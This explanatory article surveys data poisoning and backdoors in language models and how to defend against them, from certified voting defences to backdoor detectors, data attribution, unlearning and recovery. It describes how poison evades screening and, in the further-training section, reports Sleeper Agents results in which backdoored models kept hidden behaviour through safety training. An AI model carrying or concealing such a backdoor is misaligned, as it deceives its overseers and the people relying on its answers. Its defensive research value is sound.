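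A simple count of repeated requests might have exposed this version of the attack, until the attacker started rewording them. On the requests, DATE had a recall of 40% but a precision of only 2%. The researchers had removed duplicates first, and if DATE then flagged about 100 requests, as intended, it caught two of only five distinct planted requests. The attacker had apparently used each of those five about 20 times.

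Sun and colleagues studied poisoning that has no trigger for screening to find. They fine-tuned 12 open models on 1,000 ordinary examples and ten poisoned ones. In each poisoned example, the answer to a writing task, such as a poem, mentioned a chosen country, year, animal or name. When asked for a poem, the models then tended to include the chosen content. They did so 38.8% of the time on average across all models and versions of the attack, and 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70% under the version that worked best on them. On unrelated tasks, the chosen content appeared in fewer than 0.5% of answers on average. Mentioning it five times per example instead of once roughly doubled the success rate, but also made the poisoned examples easier to catch by counting words.

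In *Phantom Transfer*, none of the 11 data-level defences that the researchers tried could reliably remove one kind of poison.

When screening fails, a developer can still change how the model trains, though a change that weakens one attack may strengthen another. Sun and colleagues' attack became much less effective when they trained models to predict the requests as well as the answers, but Furukawa and Oprea's attack leaked more information with the same kind of training.

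### Partition voting

Some defences limit the effect of poisoned examples without having to detect them. The best-known, described in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), splits the training data into k parts that don't overlap and trains a separate model on each. All k models then vote on how to classify a new input, and the most common answer is used. Each training example is in only one part, so a poisoned example can change at most one vote.

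Suppose 1,000 models vote on whether a message is spam, phishing or legitimate, and the result is 700 for spam, 250 for legitimate and 50 for phishing. The attacker's best strategy is to turn "spam" votes into "legitimate" ones, since each such vote narrows the gap by two. After 225 changes, the two are tied at 475. In general, the number of changes that provably can't alter the answer is

⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2⌋

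where n₁ is the winner's votes, n₂ is the runner-up's, and the brackets mean rounding down. The term t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Here the guarantee covers 225 changes, or 224 if a tie would go to "legitimate".

The proof assumes the worst about the attacker, who may know everything about the system and take complete control of a model with one example. But it also relies on several conditions:

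- An example's own content decides which part it goes into, so adding one example can't move the others. Levine and Feizi compute a simple hash of each example to assign it.
- Training must be repeatable, so that the same part always produces the same model.
- Adding or removing an example counts as one change, but altering an existing one counts as two, because the altered version may land in a different part. The guarantee in the spam example therefore covers only 112 altered messages.
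- The poison must be a small part of the data, as *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out. An attacker who plants 10,000 examples can outvote everyone.

The developer doesn't need a clean dataset or any idea of what the attack looks like. If the number of poisoned examples is within the limit, the answer is the same as it would have been without them. That answer can still be wrong, since models trained on clean data make mistakes too. Wang and Feizi (2023) write in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that the guarantee extends to backdoors as long as the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data.

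### Why large language models don't use it

Even if every model agrees, k models can withstand at most k/2 changes. More models allow a stronger guarantee, but each learns from less data. Levine and Feizi measured this trade-off on three image datasets. In the table, the guarantee is the number of changes at which half the test images are still correctly classified and provably safe.

| Dataset | Training images | Models | Accuracy without an attack | Guarantee |
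|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

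Digits are so easy to classify that a model can learn something useful from 20 images. Photographs are harder, and beyond a certain point, adding more models lowered the accuracy and weakened the guarantee.

The results are much better if the attacker can change only the labels. Every model can then learn general visual features from all the images and use only the labels in its own part of the data. With 1,000 models, this version reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and withstood 392 wrong labels. It would suit a company that trusts its images but not the contractors who label them.

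A developer would need at least 500 models that all agreed to withstand 250 poisoned documents in pretraining. Splitting the 260 billion tokens that Souly and colleagues used for their largest model would give each of the 500 about 520 million tokens. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, compared with 13 billion for the original. Training 500 such models would take little computation, but they would produce poor text. The developer could instead give each model 13 billion parameters, but each would have far too little training text, and every answer would take 500 times as much computation as the original.

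Using smaller models shortens training when the data allows it. Wang and Feizi trained 16 narrower models on 1.28 million small images in 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-size model. But the 16 models took almost six times as long as the full-size model to classify 50,000 test images, and they can withstand at most eight changes to the training data.

There may be no way around the trade-off. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to get an answer right, then no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples in a dataset of N. They proved this for a few simple kinds of classification. If it also holds for language models, a developer who needs most of a dataset to reach the desired quality has N/n close to 1 and can guarantee almost nothing. (This is a limit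 on the best possible defence, so an undefended model may fail with far less poison.)

The conjecture also suggests that using models that learn from fewer examples would improve the guarantee. Wang and colleagues doubled the guarantee on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on traffic signs, without losing accuracy, by altering the training pictures in more useful ways.

### Cheaper guarantees

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by reusing each example in several models, but it still needs many models. Recent work has tried to provide guarantees for a single model. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) calculates a range that must contain every parameter value that training could produce under any attack within set limits. If every model in that range gives the same answer, the answer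 is safe from those attacks. The method never wrongly declares an answer safe, but it may fail to confirm one that is, because the range can include models that no attack could produce.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) removes that uncertainty for unmodified training by turning the question into an optimisation problem with an exact answer. Such problems can become extremely slow to solve as they grow, a serious obstacle for models with billions of parameters. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, return to combining models, each trained on a random sample of the data with random noise added. Their guarantees can account for both how many examples an attacker changes and how much each one changes.

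The most practical result for language models so far is for fine-tuning. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) divided 50,000 examples of an assistant choosing software tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on each part. For the typical request, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the assistant choose a different tool. Training took less than two hours on one graphics processor.

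This worked because a pretrained model can learn the task from only 100 examples. With N = 50,000 and n = 100, there are N/n = 500 copies, the number needed for a guarantee of about 250 examples. But the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, so a backdoor already in the pretrained model would be in all 500 copies. The voting models chose the right tool 67% of the time, up from 40% without fine-tuning. Each answer took 150 seconds on one processor instead of 0.3, and the only way to recover the speed was to run the copies in parallel on many processors. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answers about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the guarantee to 163 examples.

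Longer text is harder to protect because changing one token affects every later one. When Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 models on preference ratings, plain voting among the models could guarantee protection from a single poisoned rating for only about the first six tokens of an answer.

Voting can still help when there is far more poison than its guarantee covers. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the ratings to make models bring up a chosen name or topic, such as Tesla. Voting reduced the attack success rate in all 24 comparisons, in one case from 48.9% to 5.7%. This is probably partly because a word enters the answer only if it wins the vote at that position. It may also help that each model trained on a twentieth as many poisoned ratings, even though the poisoned share stayed the same. If a backdoor needs about 250 poisoned documents in each affected model's training data, an attacker would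 have to plant about 2,750 to control 11 of 20 models.

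## Finding and removing poison after training

Suppose an insurer uses a language model to recommend which repair bills to pay, and an auditor finds three inflated bills that the model recommended paying. These may be ordinary mistakes, or someone may have poisoned the model months ago. The insurer has to find out whether the model has a backdoor and, if it does, trace the data that caused it, remove the backdoor and get a trustworthy model back into service.

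### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

The insurer would probably start by rerunning its standard test of, say, 5,000 old bills with known answers. If one bill in 100,000 contains the trigger, the chance that the test includes any is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^5,000 ≈ 4.9%

Even then, a single triggered bill would look like any other error. A trigger can also be something that doesn't appear in any old bill. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of a model that turns harmful when its instructions mention a particular year.

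Researchers have developed ways to look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model produce the same odd output whatever else the prompt contains. Other methods inspect the model's parameters (weight analysis) or its internal activity, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt.

### What the TrojAI detectors achieved

TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme on backdoors, tested both approaches in competitions that began in 2020. The organisers ran teams' detectors on hidden sets of clean and poisoned models. The main score was the AUC, the chance that a detector rates a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The table shows the best trigger-inversion results that Reese and colleagues list for some of the rounds.

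| Models | Round | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | June 2020 | 0.91 |
| Text classifiers (positive or negative reviews) | March 2021 | 0.95 |
| Object detectors | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Network traffic classifiers | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

The perfect score for language models comes from a small test set, so it is weaker evidence than it looks. According to *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025), the set had 12 models, six of them poisoned, all based on Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. A detector that misses 40% of poisoned models would still have about a 5% chance of catching all six.

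The organisers had also accepted only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. When they later ran the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. An attacker who gets many attempts may be satisfied with an unreliable backdoor.

The detector BAIT looks for the attacker's planted answer instead of the trigger. A poisoned model has learned that answer as a fixed sequence, so supplying the first token tends to bring out the rest even without the trigger. BAIT adds each token in the vocabulary to the end of a set of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model continues with the same text across them. In a test on 125 language models, its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods. BAIT depends on the backdoor having a fixed answer, so a model that approves inflated bills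 in different words each time would be harder to catch.

Weight analysis is faster and worked best on small models, when the detector could learn from many clean and poisoned examples. In large models, the backdoor's traces were too faint to detect statistically. Both kinds of detector also tended to overfit to the models they were trained on, and small changes in how a model was trained could make them unreliable.

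The detectors also raised false alarms, partly because clean models can learn accidental shortcuts. If most of the cows in an image classifier's training data are standing on grass, the classifier may treat grass as a sign of a cow, and a detector can mistake the grass for a trigger. Reese and colleagues call detecting backdoors in large language models an unsolved problem, and the programme didn't test models with more than about 7 billion parameters.

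### Newer detectors for language models

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorise their poisoned examples especially well. Prompting a backdoored model with the markers that normally separate the turns of a chat can make it reproduce fragments of those examples, including the trigger. The scanner extracts possible triggers from the fragments and tests each one. A real trigger usually dominates the model's attention and makes its output much less random. Part of a trigger often works too, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact string.

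The scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 20%. The largest model had 14 billion parameters. Like BAIT, the scanner works best when the backdoor produces a fixed answer. For backdoors that made models write insecure code, which varies, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models. It also needs the model's files, so the insurer couldn't use it on a model it rents over the internet.

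Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, compared the suspect with a reference model. They took a public model that they assumed was clean and trained it to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal behaviour without the hidden part. The researchers then gave both models new prompts and added up the differences in their internal activity over all layers:

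s(x) = Σₗ ‖referenceₗ(x) − suspectₗ(x)‖

A high score means the suspect model processes prompt x in a way that its ordinary behaviour doesn't explain. In one test, the suspect quoted Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by a version of this score that compares only the direction of the activity. The ranking reached 0.78 on a scale where 1 means the groups most relevant to the backdoor come first, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a model with a fixed tag as its trigger, the ranking reached 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order.

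The method shows investigators the right subject, but they still have to find the trigger themselves. It works only if some of the prompts come close to the trigger, and the researchers had made sure their collection included a few groups of such prompts. When they tested Microsoft's idea on one of their own backdoors, they found only weak evidence that the model had memorised its poison, so the insurer would do well to try both methods.

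A linear probe can catch a backdoor as it activates, which neither of the previous methods is designed to do. To build one, researchers average the model's internal activity over each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtract one average from the other. This gives a direction d, and the score for a new prompt with internal activity h is d · h. Reese and colleagues' probes had a median AUC of 0.993 on backdoors in 40 language models, but they were built from examples of the trigger, which a defender wouldn't have.

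MacDiarmid and colleagues built probes without such examples in 2024, and the probes still reached an AUC above 0.99, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). That result comes from models with backdoors planted for research, and Reese and colleagues found that how well probes work depends on the training method. Their probes averaged 0.998 when the attacker's answer had immediately followed the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it could appear anywhere later in the text. The insurer could run a probe alongside the model and send suspicious bills to a person.

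*Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out that trigger inversion cannot detect poison that works without a trigger. The insurer would instead have to test directly for the behaviour it fears, for example by giving the model inflated bills from every garage it deals with.

### Tracing a bad answer to its training data

Suppose these checks turn up more bad approvals, and the insurer concludes that someone poisoned the model. It now has to find the training examples responsible. Data attribution estimates how much each example contributed to a given answer. The direct way is to leave out one example, retrain the model and see whether the answer changes, but a dataset of 20,000 examples would require 20,000 training runs. Influence functions estimate the effect from the model that already exists:

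influence = g_bad · H⁻¹ · g_train

Here g_train is the gradient of a training example, which describes how training on that example would move the model's parameters, and g_bad is the gradient for training on the bad answer. If the two point the same way, the example probably made the bad answer more likely. H is the curvature of the training error, and H⁻¹ gives extra weight to flat directions, in which a small push moves the model a long way.

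For example, suppose a model has only two parameters, g_bad is (3, 1), example A has the gradient (2, 1), and example B has (−1, 2). Without H, the influence of A is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7 and that of B is −3 + 2 = −1, so B seems to have made the bad answer less likely. If H gives a curvature of 2 in the first direction and 0.5 in the second, A scores 6/2 + 1/0.5 = 5 and B scores −3/2 + 2/0.5 = 2.5, so B contributed to the bad answer. Leaving out H can therefore be misleading, but H has a row and a column for every parameter, which makes it far too large to calculate for a model with billions of parameters.

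In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) left it out anyway because they only wanted to rank examples. They also calculated gradients only for the last four blocks of the model's layers, and compressed them. They tested the method on Betley and colleagues' insecure code, which makes models trained on it misbehave on unrelated subjects. They mixed the 6,000 insecure examples with 6,000 similar secure ones and scored each by how well its gradient matched those of the model's harmful answers. The AUC here is the chance that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one.

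| Test | Mistral, 24 billion parameters | Qwen, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on insecure code | 0.431 | 0.552 |
| After training on insecure code | 0.865 | 0.604 |
| After training, but with the other model's harmful answers | 0.832 | 0.247 |

The method worked clearly on Mistral but barely on Qwen. When given Mistral's harmful answers, the Qwen model ranked the examples worse than chance, so an investigator can't assume that one model's gradients will explain another's behaviour.

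Half of the examples in this test were insecure, but real poison is usually much rarer. If the insurer had 50 poisoned examples among 20,000, about 2,700 clean examples would rank above each poisoned one on average at an AUC of 0.865, and about 7,900 would at 0.604. The ranking could shorten a search, but staff would still have to read thousands of examples.

The computing time is manageable for fine-tuning data. Reddy and colleagues processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 AI processors, using a small model (600 million parameters). At that speed, 100 million pretraining documents of similar length would take about four and a half days. Using the suspect model itself would take much longer if that model were large.

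They then removed the 20% of those examples that best matched a collection of unsafe answers, and trained new models on the rest. On one small model, this reduced the success rate of a standard attack on its safety rules from 47.7% to 37%. Removing the same number of examples based on a language model's assessment of their content reduced it only to 47.3%. The result shows that gradients can be used to find harmful examples that look harmless. Nobody had deliberately poisoned this dataset, though, so it doesn't show that the method can find examples planted by an attacker.

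Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) got much better results on backdoors with a trigger by comparing the model's internal activity instead of its parameters (*Where Did It Go Wrong?*). They argue that one example's effect is spread too thinly over billions of parameters to measure well. Their method describes each example by the model's internal state just before it answers and the change to that state that would produce the answer. They tested it by planting backdoor examples in the fine-tuning data of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Of the 250 examples the method ranked highest, more than 99% were poisoned, compared with 4% to 6% for a standard influence function.

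This was a fairly easy case, because the planted examples and the bad answers they caused had the same trigger. An investigator also needs a bad answer to start from and the training data, so if the backdoor came with a model the insurer downloaded, only the publisher can trace it.

### Further clean training

The cheapest repair is to continue training the model on clean data. Backdoors often fade this way, as they did in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but not always. In a 2024 study, *Sleeper Agents*, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere built backdoored models and then put them through safety training. According to Huang, Puri and colleagues' summary in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), some backdoors survived training on good examples, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers provoke bad behaviour and train the model not to repeat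 it. Adversarial training may even have taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which would make a backdoor harder to find.

Later researchers had more success with training designed to remove backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a method that disturbs a model's internal activity during training and teaches it to behave well despite the disturbance. This method removed backdoors more effectively, even though the defenders didn't know the trigger.

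Huang and colleagues tried to remove backdoors from AI agents with 8 billion parameters by adding a second backdoor with a trigger they knew, then training the agents to ignore that trigger. They hoped the original backdoor would disappear too. Adding the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the originals. In some of the other cases, the old trigger now set off the new backdoor's action. After the agents were trained to ignore the new trigger, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

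The researchers could check because they knew the original triggers, but the insurer wouldn't know whether its model was one of the 35 or one of the five. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the old trigger in a repaired model's internal activity, although the model no longer responded to it. *LLM Forensics* (2026), a study of backdoors that switch a model's language, found that the parts of the model that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the response. Disabling the detecting parts may therefore leave the backdoor working.

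A repair can also damage the model. TrojAI scored both effects together:

fidelity = (fall in attack success / attack success before) × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

A repair's fidelity is the fraction of attack success it removes multiplied by the fraction of accuracy it preserves. If a repair cuts attack success from 95% to 5% and accuracy from 80% to 76%, its fidelity is (90/95) × (76/80) = 0.90. On image classifiers, deleting suspicious parameters scored 0.52. A program that corrected the classifier's internal activity while the classifier ran scored above 0.9, but it had been trained on 288 other classifiers, half of them poisoned. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without harming the model is still unsolved.

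### Unlearning

If the insurer has identified poisoned examples, it can try to make the model unlearn them. *Delta-Influence* (2024) explains that the result should ideally match a model retrained without those examples. Most methods only approximate this. Many come from privacy research, where the aim is to make a model forget a person's data. *Position* (2026) argues that poison is harder to unlearn, because the model has to lose a behaviour as well as memorised text.

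*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024) tested existing unlearning methods on several kinds of poison, and the methods failed to remove the poison's effects. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues saw some promise in the methods but little benefit over retraining so far. Results also vary with the attack. In *MUBox* (2025), one method handled 2,500 mislabelled pictures but damaged the classifier's accuracy when it had to unlearn 5,000. *RapidUn* (2025) reports progress on a language model with 8 billion parameters, where giving more weight to the most influential examples reduced attack success more than the other approximate methods tested.

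### Does the insurer have to start again?

In the experiments above, several repairs removed backdoors from existing models, so removing poison does not always require retraining the model from scratch.

Retraining from scratch can also fail. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports experiments in which 1% of the training data was manipulated. The harm remained even when the researchers knew 80% of the manipulated examples and retrained without them. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, explain that the unidentified poisoned examples put the trigger into the new model.

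Unlearning can work better than retraining when only some of the poisoned data is known. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* found that one method removed a simple BadNets backdoor from an image classifier when only 10% of the poisoned images had been identified. The method weakens the parameters that matter much more to the known poison than to other data. All the poisoned images had the same trigger, so a sample was probably enough to find the parameters involved. Schoepf and Foster improved the method and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. These results are for particular attacks on image classifiers, and a language model with a subtler backdoor may be much harder to repair.

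Nobody can yet prove that a repaired language model is free of a backdoor. Retraining on data known to be clean gives more assurance, because the new model can't have learned the backdoor from that data. For a model that approves payments, that assurance may be worth the cost of retraining.

The insurer may not have to retrain from the beginning, though. Developers often save checkpoints, which are copies of the model from different points in training. Training can restart from a checkpoint saved before the poison entered, so only the later part has to be repeated. This works well when the poison arrived in one batch of fine-tuning data. It saves almost nothing when 250 poisoned documents are scattered at random through pretraining, because the first one appears, on average, about 0.4% of the way through.

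### Getting a clean model back into service

Suppose the insurer fine-tunes its model at the end of every month, starting from the previous month's version and adding about 2,000 examples. It has kept every checkpoint and data batch, with lineage records that connect them. Staff trace the bad approvals to 60 examples that one account added in May.

They can put April's model back into service the same day. It lacks the last few months of training, but the May examples can't have affected it. They then remove everything that account supplied and repeat the training for May through August, which takes 16 hours at four hours per run. They can test the repaired model on the bills that exposed the problem and compare its answers with April's. They can also use the dates to identify which payments to review, about 12,000 bills from June to September if the insurer handles 3,000 a month.

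Now suppose the insurer overwrote its model every month and merged all the examples into one file without dates or authors. Data attribution might lead staff to 45 of the 60 poisoned examples, but they wouldn't know that 15 were left. They could download the original model again and retrain it on data that seems clean, but those 15 examples might restore part of the backdoor. Meanwhile, they would have to switch the assistant off or keep using a model they don't trust. They would also have no earlier version for comparison, and might have to review every bill since the assistant went into service.

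Old checkpoints don't help if the backdoor was already in the model the insurer downloaded, because April's version would have it too. Staff can check by running the suspicious bills through the original download. If that model also approves them, the insurer should look for a different one to build on. Either way, the insurer should keep an offline copy of the poisoned model. If someone later discovers the trigger, staff can confirm that it works on that copy, then try it on the repaired model.
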